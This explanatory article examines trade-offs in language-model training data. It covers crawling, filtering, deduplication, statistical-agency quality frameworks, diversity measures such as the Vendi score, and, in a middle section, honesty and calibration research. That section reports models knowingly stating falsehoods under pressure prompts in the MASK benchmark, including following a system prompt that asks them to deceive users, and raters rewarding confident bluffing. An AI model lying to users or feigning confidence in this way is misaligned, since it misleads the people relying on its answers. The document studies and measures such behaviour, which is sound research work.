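# Trade-offs between accuracy, diversity, representativeness and objectivity in the training data of language models

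## What is a training corpus, and what do honesty and calibration mean?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a passage. A chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. Developers fit the probabilities to a training corpus, a body of text that for a large model contains trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. The corpus largely determines which facts a model can reproduce and which languages it handles well. It is much less clear how far the corpus determines whether the model's answers are honest.

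People who assemble a corpus want it to be accurate (its statements are true), diverse (it covers many topics, styles, sources and views), representative (its make-up matches some population of people or texts) and objective (its content and presentation are not slanted). They can't have all four at once. A filter that favours encyclopedic prose probably removes some errors, but also dialect and forum talk. A corpus that reflects what people write online includes their mistakes. National statistical agencies have long faced similar conflicts in censuses and surveys, and they handle them by judging each dimension of quality separately against the data's purpose. To do the same for training text, it helps to know how developers make a corpus and what it means to call a model honest or calibrated.

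### From web page to chatbot

Most of the text comes from web pages. Crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find, collect these pages in bulk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, describes a crawler called ClaudeBot. It follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may fetch, and it skips pages behind a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. Site owners therefore partly decide what the developer can collect. A newspaper that blocks crawlers is missing however good its reporting is, unless the developer gets the text some other way. Anthropic also adds public and private datasets, and synthetic text, meaning text that other models wrote.

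A downloaded page is full of code, menus, advertisements and cookie notices. Engineers use an extraction program to separate the article from the rest, and their choice of program determines, often without their meaning it to, whether tables, formulas and reader comments survive. They then use a small classifier to estimate the language of each page, and keep pages in the languages they want if the classifier's score is high enough. Pages that are in dialect or switch between two languages tend to get low scores. Engineers also apply heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules such as removing pages that are very short, have too high a proportion of symbols or keep repeating the same line. Whoever writes such a rule decides whether to keep millions of pages that almost nobody reads.

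Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short fingerprint of each document and compare fingerprints. For near-copies, engineers must choose how much overlap counts as the same text. That choice affects how often a fact appears in the corpus, as well as the corpus's size. If four hundred sites carry the same news agency story, deduplication may leave only one copy, so a fact that appeared four hundred times in the crawl now appears once.

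The quality filter is the step that most openly depends on taste. A team collects examples of text it considers good, or has a language model rate a sample, and trains a classifier to recognise similar text. The classifier scores every document, and the team discards those below a threshold. "Quality" here means resemblance to the chosen examples, so the people who chose them decide what counts as quality for the whole corpus.

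Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Anthropic says only that it uses "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and such brief descriptions are normal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the average developer's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps around training data.

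Developers then give each remaining source (web pages, books, code, scientific papers) a weight, so a model may train on a small source several times and on only part of a large one. They often choose the weights by training small trial models and comparing their test scores. The people who wrote the tests therefore influence the corpus, though they may never have wanted to.

Pretraining follows. The computer adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers, to make the corpus as predictable as possible. In symbols, it lowers the average of

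$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

over all positions $t$, where $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next. Nobody selects text at this point. The formula also contains no term for truth: a model lowers its loss by predicting a false sentence correctly just as it does with a true one. The result is a base model, which continues text and may well continue a question with more questions.

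Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant, and developers again select what it learns from, on a smaller scale. They first train it on example conversations. People used to write most of these, but models now write many of them. According to xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, the previous model, Grok 4.5, generated example solutions, and model-based checks screened out problematic ones. Next, raters compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms for this. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then produces answers, receives a score for each from the reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs, and shifts towards answers that score well. At this stage, the raters, the people who wrote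 their instructions and the designers of the automatic checks are selecting behaviour more than text. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that raters mark down "I don't know" and reward confident fluency, which teaches the model to bluff. The paper is a philosophical argument with no experiment of its own, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia.

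The model may answer "Canberra" with high confidence, and give the same answer however the person words the question. The answer is truthful because it is true, and honest because it matches what the model treats as true.

A language model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" every time, however the question is worded. The answer is false and therefore not truthful, but it is still honest. It is also a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement. A likely source is the many people online who make the same mistake.

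The model may also answer "Sydney" because an operator has set it up to sell "capital city tours" of Sydney, even though it answers "Canberra" every time under neutral questioning. The user sees the same answer as before, but this time it is dishonest, which nobody could discover by checking an atlas.

Finally, the model may answer "I don't know". This makes no false claim about Australia's capital, but it is honest only if the model's answers under neutral questioning vary, for example between Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. If the model always answers Canberra when asked neutrally, "I don't know" is an evasion.

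A model's tendency to abstain varies separately from its knowledge. If a model gains knowledge but also guesses more, its accuracy can improve while it gets worse at avoiding wrong answers. AA-Omniscience tests models on factual questions without web access and classes each response as correct, incorrect or abstained. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but had a 6% higher hallucination rate. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, ranked first on the test's measure of factual recall but fifteenth on its measure of avoiding wrong answers.

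All of this depends on the phrase "what the model treats as true", which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes testable. The paper defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. It leaves open whether this is belief in the human sense. A model is inaccurate when its belief $B$ is false. It lies when it makes a statement $S$ with $S \neq B$, intending that someone accept $S$ as true.

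### How MASK tests honesty apart from accuracy

Many tests that developers present as honesty tests only check whether answers are correct, so a model that knows more looks more honest. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each contains a proposition with a blank (such as the US poverty rate in 2020), the true value (11.4%), a pressure prompt written by a person to elicit a false statement, and neutral questions about the same fact. The prompts fall into six types. Some require the model to report a well-known fact in a role where the fact is inconvenient. Others ask it to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent a statistic, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. In the sixth type, the system prompt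 (the operator's standing instructions) privately supplies a fact and encourages the model to tell the user something different.

The test gives the model the pressure prompt once. Separately, it asks the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions it adds two related questions. If the answers disagree, the model is counted as having no belief. A second language model reads each response and extracts the answer it gives. Ordinary code then compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy. On 150 examples the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

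Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, and no model was openly honest on more than 46%. The prompt writers worked adversarially against a set of existing models, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 between compute and accuracy and −0.60 between compute and honesty.

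The scoring could account for some of that second figure. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions and cases where a model has no stable belief both count in its favour. Small models have stable beliefs less often. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, evasion and missing belief together make up roughly 25–35% of responses. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its makers defended not counting evasions as lies, but granted that a lie of omission, which misleads, gets the same mark as a harmless refusal to answer.

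The best honesty scores have risen since the paper. On the 500 private examples, Scale Labs reports scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning, 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and 72% without it, 45% for DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version), and 43% for Mistral Medium 3. These scores are from September 2025 or earlier, since Scale AI's *MASK* page already listed them that month. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a stricter, normalized version of the score and reports 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta.

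Recent results on honesty are mixed. Opus 5 lied slightly more often than two other Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models in Anthropic's comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with a system prompt that asks for a false claim if the claim seems harmless.

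xAI's numbers show how much depends on the grading. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* recounts that the company set itself a ceiling of 50% dishonesty on MASK and within about a week released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. For Grok 4.6, in August 2026, xAI reports 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. But it now uses a corrected grading in which a response does not count as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. There is a case for that, since lying requires an intent to be believed. Ren and colleagues had already tried to exclude plainly fictional settings, though, and nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the fall is better behaviour.

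*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B while it runs raised its MASK honesty from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%, with no change to the training corpus. A good part of what MASK measures therefore seems to depend on how a model uses what it has learned, and Ren and colleagues likewise credit design decisions and fine-tuning for the higher scores. The corpus may still matter, though. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later study in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty from one family to another. It names pretraining data as one possible reason, along with architecture and alignment strategy, but the study did not separate the effects of the three.

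### Calibration, with a worked example

Honesty and truthfulness apply to single answers. Calibration only shows over many. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $q$, a share $q$ are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q.$$

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. The confidence can be a number that the model states in words, or the probability it assigns to the letter of a multiple-choice option. Confidence is harder to measure for free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence. By this measure,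 fine-tuned models are often not well calibrated, but base models are, because a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy would add to the loss in a way that pretraining could easily correct.

To put a number on miscalibration, researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b \rvert$$

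Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. Take a model that answers ten questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The calibration error is 0.15 + 0.00 + 0.08 = 0.23. Comparing mean confidence (67%) with overall accuracy (60%) would give a difference of only 0.07, because the overconfidence in the top row and the underconfidence in the bottom row partly cancel. Ten questions are also far too few to measure calibration reliably. The bottom row contains a single answer, which is either right or wrong, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of 0.20 or 0.80 there.

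A model can have a low calibration error and know nothing. If it guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence each time, it will be right about a quarter of the time, and its calibration error will be close to zero. Another model may get 90% of its answers right and report 100% confidence in all of them. It is far more useful, but its calibration error is 0.10, and users can't tell from its confidence which tenth of its answers to doubt. The Center for AI Safety's index of risky behaviour tests calibration separately from honesty, with overconfidence on hard academic questions and lying under pressure as separate tests (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*).

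Even if a model's probabilities are calibrated, the confidence it expresses in words may not be. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to fifty trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. If it words every reply as "The answer is X", a reader who trusts the wording will be wrong on the other fifteen. The model would pass an evaluation of its probabilities but fail one based on the confidence its sentences convey.

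## How do statistical agencies judge data quality, and does their method fit training text?

Honesty and calibration are properties of a finished model, but developers choose the training text before the model exists, so they need a way to judge the text itself. Statistical agencies judge data only relative to a purpose, which the US Census Bureau's *Definition of Data Quality* (2006) calls "fitness for use". When the Bureau plans a data product, it first identifies the main customers and how they will use the data. A table of average farm income by county could be good enough for planning a subsidy but useless for deciding whether a particular farmer should get a loan.

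### The US framework

*A Framework for Data Quality* (FCSM 20-04, 2020) gives US federal agencies a list of the ways data can fall short. FCSM is the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, whose members come from the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies. The framework builds on the Information Quality Act, a US law of 2000, and divides quality into three domains and eleven dimensions.

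| Domain | Dimension | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Relevance | Do the data meet the needs of present and future users? |
| Utility | Accessibility | Can users easily obtain and understand the data and their documentation? |
| Utility | Timeliness | How long after an event do data about it become available? |
| Utility | Punctuality | Did the data come out on the planned date? |
| Utility | Granularity | How much detail do the data give by time, place or group? |
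| Objectivity | Accuracy and reliability | How close are estimates to the true values, and would a repeat measurement agree? |
| Objectivity | Coherence | Do definitions and methods stay the same over time and match those of related data? |
| Integrity | Scientific integrity | Do the producers follow scientific standards, free of political influence? |
| Integrity | Credibility | Do users trust the producer, given its qualifications and record? |
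| Integrity | Computer and physical security | Could anyone see or change the data without permission? |
| Integrity | Confidentiality | Does private information stay private? |

Accuracy has an exact meaning in this setting. An agency wants to know some quantity $\theta$, such as the share of households without a car, and publishes an estimate $\hat\theta$. Over many repetitions of the survey, the average squared error would be

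$$E\big[(\hat\theta - \theta)^2\big] = \big(E[\hat\theta] - \theta\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If a survey never reaches people without a telephone, and those people own fewer cars, its estimate of car ownership is biased upward however many people the interviewers call. A small survey drawn from a perfect list of households is right on average, but its result varies a lot from one round to the next.

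To apply the framework, agency staff list the threats to each dimension, meaning anything that could lower quality on it. FCSM supplies a starting list, with nine threats to accuracy, more than for any other dimension. One is coverage error, a mismatch between the list an agency samples from and the population it wants to describe. Another is measurement error, the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Staff then look for ways to reduce the most serious threats, check whether each remedy makes another dimension worse, and record their decisions. The agency keeps the full record for whoever runs the programme next. Users get shorter versions, the shortest being a few sentences on where the data came from, what they are suitable for and how likely they are to mislead. FCSM doesn't weight the dimensions or add them up, and it considers finding the best metrics for all of them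 unfinished work. It has since published case studies of agencies trying the framework.

One of FCSM's examples is quite similar to how developers filter web text. US businesses choose an industry code from a long list on their tax forms. About 20% of the codes on sole proprietors' forms were wrong between 2007 and 2016. Statisticians at the tax authority check codes by hand for the figures they publish, and FCSM suggests using the checked records to build a model that corrects the rest. The quality filters that developers train for web pages work in much the same way, although a web page has no correct quality score in the way that a business has one correct industry code.

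### Canada and Europe

Statistics Canada uses six dimensions: relevance, accuracy, timeliness, accessibility, interpretability and coherence. Interpretability means that users have the background information they need to understand the figures, such as definitions and collection methods. FCSM counts this under accessibility. None of the six dimensions is called objectivity, but *Data quality*, a Statistics Canada guide for the public, includes a question under accuracy about whether anyone outside influenced the information.

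The European Statistics Code of Practice is broader, because it covers how an agency is run as well as what it publishes. The Code has 16 principles, according to Eurostat's twentieth-anniversary article, *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025). Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute, in *European Statistics Code of Practice principles*, groups them under institutional environment, statistical processes and statistical output. The output principles resemble the Canadian dimensions. They are relevance, accuracy and reliability, timeliness and punctuality, coherence and comparability, and accessibility and clarity. Impartiality and objectivity, though, come under institutional environment, along with professional independence and adequate resources. Objectivity in the Code is therefore mainly a duty of the statistical office to the public, whereas in the US framework it is mainly a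 property of data.

So the agencies broadly agree on what to check but not on how to group the checks. FCSM admits that its grouping is approximate, since inaccurate data also damage an agency's credibility, which it places in a different domain. An auditor of training text probably needn't worry much about which heading a problem goes under, as long as it appears under one.

### Two trade-offs from agency practice

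Timeliness often conflicts with accuracy. The Census Bureau gives the example of people who don't answer a survey. Accuracy improves each time interviewers go back to them, but a near-perfect response rate is of little use if the results arrive after the customer has made the decision. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a series of estimates of gross domestic product, from quick, rough ones to slower, more accurate ones. Users who need a number early can have one, knowing it will be revised.

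According to FCSM, US airlines normally take a month to report their passenger numbers, and the Bureau of Transportation Statistics takes another month to process the reports and resolve inconsistencies. That was too slow when the pandemic arrived in 2020, so the bureau first estimated the change from the reports of the biggest airlines, which tend to file sooner. Users wanted something faster still, so it turned to daily counts of people passing through airport security. It described these counts as a rough indicator because they include airline and airport staff. The bureau knowingly used a worse measure of passengers because speed mattered more for that purpose.

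Granularity conflicts with confidentiality. Researchers want figures for small areas and narrow groups, but a table that breaks a village down by age and occupation may identify its only dentist. An agency can merge categories, which loses detail. It can add artificial noise to the figures, which reduces accuracy. It can also keep the detailed file in a secure research centre, which makes access slower and more expensive. FCSM mentions the idea of a fixed "privacy budget", part of which is used up by every publication from a dataset. Each remedy makes some other dimension of quality worse, and the framework mainly requires agencies to record which one.

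Developers of language models make similar choices, usually without a public record. Adding last week's news to a corpus makes it more timely but brings in reports that nobody has had time to correct. Deleting personal details from web pages protects people but may also remove facts.

### Where the four aims of curation fit

Of the four aims of people who assemble a corpus, only accuracy is a separate dimension for all of these agencies.

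| Aim for a corpus | US framework | Canadian dimensions | European Code | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A dimension, with reliability | A dimension | Principle 12, with reliability | Yes, once someone says what the text should be accurate about |
| Objectivity | A whole domain, containing accuracy and coherence | No dimension; outside influence comes under accuracy | Principle 6, with impartiality, as a duty of the institution | Partly |
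| Representativeness | Mostly under accuracy, as coverage | Under accuracy, as coverage | No separate principle | Yes, once someone names the target population |
| Diversity | No counterpart; granularity and relevance come nearest | No counterpart; relevance comes nearest | No counterpart; relevance comes nearest | Poorly |

Corpus builders tend to treat representativeness as a rival of accuracy, while statistical agencies treat it as part of accuracy. Statistics Canada lists "Check the representativeness of the data" among its accuracy guidelines and the coverage rate among its accuracy indicators. The two groups differ because "accuracy" covers two different things. FCSM, drawing on research on total survey error, separates errors of measurement, which affect a single observation, from errors of representation, which affect how well a set of observations portrays a population. Suppose an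 agency surveys people about which city is the capital of Australia, and 30% say Sydney. If 30% of the population really believes that, the survey is accurate, even though those answers are false. A corpus with the same answers in the same proportions would accurately show what people believe but would be a poor source of facts about Australia. Accuracy and representativeness conflict in a corpus because people want the same text to serve both purposes.

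The agencies' standard of objectivity only partly fits training text. FCSM requires information to be accurate and unbiased both in substance and in presentation. The second requirement is useful for text because a collection of true statements can still be slanted. A corpus could include reports of every burglary by immigrants and none by anyone else, and each document would still pass a fact check. Agencies have established definitions and methods that determine what "unbiased" means for an unemployment rate, but people disagree about what an unbiased article about abortion would look like, and the agencies' frameworks can't resolve that dispute.

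Agencies don't treat variety as a goal in itself. A sample of voters should be as varied as the voters are, and extra variety would be an error. Granularity is related to variety, because an agency can only publish figures for a small group if it has enough observations from that group. Agencies therefore sometimes survey more people from a small group than its share of the population would require. A developer who gives extra weight to Welsh text is doing something similar, but to make the model write good Welsh, not to publish a figure. Relevance is also related to variety, since a corpus with no legal text is of little use for a model that will answer legal questions.

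The closest match comes from business data. Wang and Guarascio (1991), in *Dimensions of Data Quality*, asked people who use data which of its attributes matter to them. They collected more than 170 candidate attributes from business students and people working in industry, reduced these to 118 questions, and mailed the questionnaire to 1,500 alumni of MIT's business school. Using the 355 usable replies, they grouped attributes that people rated similarly into 20 dimensions, including "Variety of Data & Data Sources" and, as separate dimensions, objectivity and accuracy. The respondents rated believability, added value and relevancy as more important than accuracy. These were managers and consultants describing business databases in 1991, so their ratings are weak evidence about training text. Still, the study gives some reason to treat diversity as a separate dimension when judging a corpus,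 rather than as part of granularity.

Agencies also check several things that the four aims leave out, including security and timeliness. Timeliness matters for text because articles can be withdrawn after they are published. The OECD cites an experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted scientific articles, thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. An agency that revises a figure can mark the old one as superseded, but in a corpus an article and its retraction notice may be unconnected documents, or the notice may be missing. Security matters because somebody could plant false pages for crawlers to collect. FCSM's 2020 list of threats also includes computer-generated data, because bots had answered surveys that pay respondents. This is a bigger concern for text from today's web, since models now write a good deal of it.

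### Does the analogy hold?

*Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem*, a statistician's paper on the United Nations' quality manual, raises a serious objection to borrowing any of these methods. It argues that frameworks for official statistics "cannot be directly applied to data", using "statistics" for the numbers an agency publishes and "data" for the material it makes them from. An agency designs each statistic for particular users who want particular information, and it judges its input data only by whether they help to produce that statistic. Data in general can serve almost any purpose, and the people responsible for them know only some of the users, so they can't balance every user's needs.

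The paper gives examples of requirements that stop making sense. Agencies study their revisions to find out how far off their early estimates were, but much data is produced once and never revised. Agencies also promise to use personal records only for statistical purposes, whereas governments' data strategies try to encourage new uses.

A training corpus is an extreme case of data in this sense, since one model may draft wedding speeches, check tax returns and explain chemotherapy. The formula for accuracy also compares an estimate with a true value, $\theta$, but a trillion tokens of web text are not an estimate of anything, so there is no $\theta$. One could define a quantity, such as the share of factual statements in the corpus that are true, but the result would depend on how one counts statements in a novel, or the same false claim on four hundred sites.

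One reply is that fitness for use was designed for this problem. If data are good only relative to a purpose, data with many purposes need many judgements. FCSM accepts that many uses make utility harder to assess. It asks producers to describe the data well enough for users to judge whether the data suit their own purposes, and doesn't require producers to foresee every use. FCSM also says that the framework covers data not collected for statistics, including administrative records, satellite images and web-scraped data.

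That last point is weaker than it looks, because FCSM is referring to scraped data that an agency uses to produce statistics, such as online prices that feed into a price index. FCSM states that its framework is for statistical use and decision-making rather than "operational purposes", and training a chatbot is much more like an operational purpose. It also reports, from workshops with agencies, that concerns about survey data transfer fairly easily to other structured records, but that there are "fewer parallels" for unstructured sources, and web text is highly unstructured. The problems it lists for future research include how to assess the coverage of data collected without a sampling plan, as all web crawls are.

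The argument from fitness for use is stronger, provided that someone states a use. In a corpus for a model that will answer tenants' questions about Scottish housing law, for example, the relevant text is Scottish, and text about English law does harm because it is similar but wrong for Scotland. Timeliness means including the latest statute. Coverage means including the problems that tenants have, which may be rare in textbooks. The share of the corpus's statements about Scottish tenancies that match the law in force serves as a rough $\theta$, and a lawyer could estimate it from a random sample. Outdated web pages about housing law would hardly matter for a model that helps novelists. A general-purpose model has no single list of requirements, but its developer could still pick out the uses where mistakes do the most harm and judge the corpus against each of them. US guidance on the Information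 Quality Act similarly calls for higher quality where data have a higher impact.

The United Kingdom's *Government Data Quality Framework* extends the method beyond statistics to government data in general, including the records behind public services. According to *Assuring quality in the new data ecosystem*, one of the framework's five principles is to know your users and their needs. The same paper suggests that the checks agencies already run on their source data could be a basis for judging data more widely, if statisticians first find out what companies and other data holders are doing.

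A harder problem is predicting how faults in the corpus will affect the trained model's behavior. An agency that combines a survey with tax records can usually say, at least roughly, how an error in the tax records will affect the published figure, because its staff wrote the estimation procedure. Nobody can calculate from a list of a corpus's faults how often the trained model will lie. FCSM's advice on combined data is more helpful here than its dimensions. When errors from many sources interact, it recommends judging the final product as a whole instead of adding up the effects of each error. It suggests comparing the product with a trusted source, checking it against known facts, and changing one processing decision at a time to see how much the result changes. The equivalent for a corpus would be to train the small trial models that developers already use for weighting sources, with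 and without a given source or filter, and test them for honesty and calibration.

The agencies' procedure therefore seems to transfer to training text better than their measurements do. An auditor can state what the data will be used for, go through the quality dimensions, and record the threats and the drawbacks of each remedy. But most of the agencies' numbers for these dimensions, such as response rates and sampling variances, have no meaning for a web crawl. Someone will have to devise replacements and show that they predict something about the model.

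### What the agencies have done about AI

Statistical agencies have done a lot of work on AI, but their publications are about using AI to read statistics or to produce them. None of the documents described here includes a quality score for a language model's training corpus.

In May 2025, FCSM published *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (report FCSM 25-03), in which Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) respond to the fact that many people now get official figures from chatbots. They want agencies to describe each variable more fully and to offer the data through interfaces that a chatbot can query directly, so that it can look up the current unemployment rate instead of recalling an old one. They propose that agencies ask a range of chatbots for well-known figures, record which answers are wrong and why, improve one or two important datasets, and test again. They list outdated training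 data as one possible cause of wrong answers, along with ambiguous descriptions and hallucination. Their remedy is to give the model better data when it answers, without changing the training corpus. At a January 2026 webinar summarised in NISS's *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data* (2026), a data scientist from the US Department of Commerce presented a project of this kind, built on a standard for connecting AI systems to outside data.

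Gerard (2026), in *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI*, reports that many US statistical agencies are beginning to adopt AI to work faster and need to evaluate how well it performs. These agencies have two sets of guidance to follow, FCSM 20-04 for the data and the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the AI. Neither refers to the other. *When AI Enters Federal Statistics* (2026), a preprint from February, compares the eleven FCSM dimensions with the 72 subcategories of the NIST framework and finds 104 links between them, as well as structural gaps on both sides. A comparison like this could save an auditor some work by connecting concerns about data with concerns about AI systems, but it deals with agencies that use AI to produce statistics.

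The Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms (Yung and colleagues, 2022), also written for statistical offices, sets standards for the machine learning they use, including accuracy and reproducibility. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, extend it in two ways that would matter for a corpus. They argue that fairness should be a quality dimension of its own, so that an office checks whether a model works equally well for different groups, in addition to how well it works on average. They also examine the data, both alone and together with the learning method, which the original framework did not do explicitly. Most of the models they consider predict a known kind of outcome from labelled examples, in tasks such as processing survey answers. An office can compare each of these predictions with a correct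 label, but most of the text in a pretraining corpus has no such label.

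## Does filtering for quality cost diversity?

A quality filter keeps the web pages that most resemble texts the developer has chosen as good. Strict filters often make a corpus less diverse, and how much depends on the chosen texts. Whether this harms the trained model depends largely on how much computing power the developer has.

### How a quality filter scores a page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual quality filter scores web pages. The filter starts from a reference set of chosen texts. For LLaMA, Meta's family of models, this was Wikipedia. For DCLM, a widely used open corpus, it was answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a collection of synthetic instructions and answers. A program then turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. A simple classifier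 learns to distinguish the embeddings of reference texts from those of ordinary web pages, and gives every page a score between 0 and 1.

If the classifier is as good as it can be, the score of a page $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{web}}$ are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and on the web. Suppose short biographies make up 2 in every 1,000 documents in both places. They score 0.5. Worked physics problems make up 1 in 1,000 reference texts but only 1 in 10,000 web pages, so they score 0.91, although they are half as common in the reference set as biographies. A page gets a high score by resembling the reference texts and also by being unusual for the web.

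The formula has no term for truth, so a polished article about a miracle cure may score well and a correct but clumsy forum reply may score badly. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) ran news articles through the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, and found no significant difference in score between factually reliable and unreliable sources (p = 0.085). On about 12,000 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's score depended more on the essay question than on the examiners' mark.

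The filter doesn't reproduce the reference set very well. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strictly filtered text, with enough text each time that no model saw a page twice. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But with most reference sets, the models first got better at predicting the reference texts and then got worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filtering led to worse predictions than no filtering. To find out why, the researchers split one reference set into tenths by score. Stricter filtering improved the models' predictions of the top tenth and worsened their predictions of the bottom tenth. The filter had in effect selected pages similar to the part of the reference set that least resembled web text, which was also the part closest to the test questions.

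Filtering does improve test scores, but "quality" here seems to mean something like similarity to the style and subjects of exams. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters to remove bad text at scale but advise against using them to select a tiny "golden" subset, which would lack diversity.

### Measuring diversity before and after

The simplest measure of diversity starts from a list of topics. If a share $p_i$ of the documents belongs to topic $i$, the entropy of the shares is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and the effective number of topics is

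$$D = e^{H}.$$

Ten equally common topics give $D = 10$. If nearly all documents are about one of the ten, $D$ is close to 1.

This measure treats two documents on the same topic as identical and two on different topics as having nothing in common. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the topic list with a similarity function, which gives each pair of documents a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For $n$ documents, these numbers form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ describe how the documents spread over independent directions, and they add up to 1, so they can take the place of the topic shares:

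$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

The score is $n$ if no two documents have anything in common and 1 if all are identical. Ecologists use the same method to count the effective number of species in a forest.

Suppose a corpus contains two physics articles, a forum thread about plumbing and a curry recipe. The physics articles have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. A filter trained on encyclopedia text keeps only the physics articles.

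| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 2 |
| Topic shares | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Effective number of topics | 2.83 | 1 |
| Eigenvalues of $K/n$ | 0.375, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Vendi score | 3.75 | 1.75 |

The two remaining articles count as 1.75 documents because they overlap. With a similarity function that compared only writing style, the thread and the recipe might overlap too, and the score before filtering would be lower. An auditor therefore has to report the similarity function along with the Vendi score. The score also takes a lot of computation for a large collection. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the computation generally grows with the cube of the number of documents. For short embeddings, Friedman and Dieng give a shortcut that makes it grow in proportion to the number of documents.

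In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the topics in several filtered corpora with those in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which the corpora come. They sorted 50 million documents from each corpus, including Common Crawl, into 26 broad topics. The entropies they report correspond to 21.7 effective topics for Common Crawl, 19.8 for DCLM and 13.3 for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that a classifier selected for educational value. Nearly half of FineWeb-Edu's documents belong to its three largest topics.

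DCLM's filter is also very strict, but it reduced the effective number of topics by less than a tenth. When the researchers used 105 narrower categories, DCLM was more varied than Common Crawl, with about 70 effective categories against 60. Perhaps unfiltered pages are concentrated in a few narrow categories, and the filter removes many of them. A strict filter need not narrow a corpus's range of topics much, and the choice of reference texts seems to matter a good deal. Topic counts would miss other losses of diversity, though. For example, a filter could keep every topic but only the pages written like a textbook.

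### Selecting for quality and diversity together

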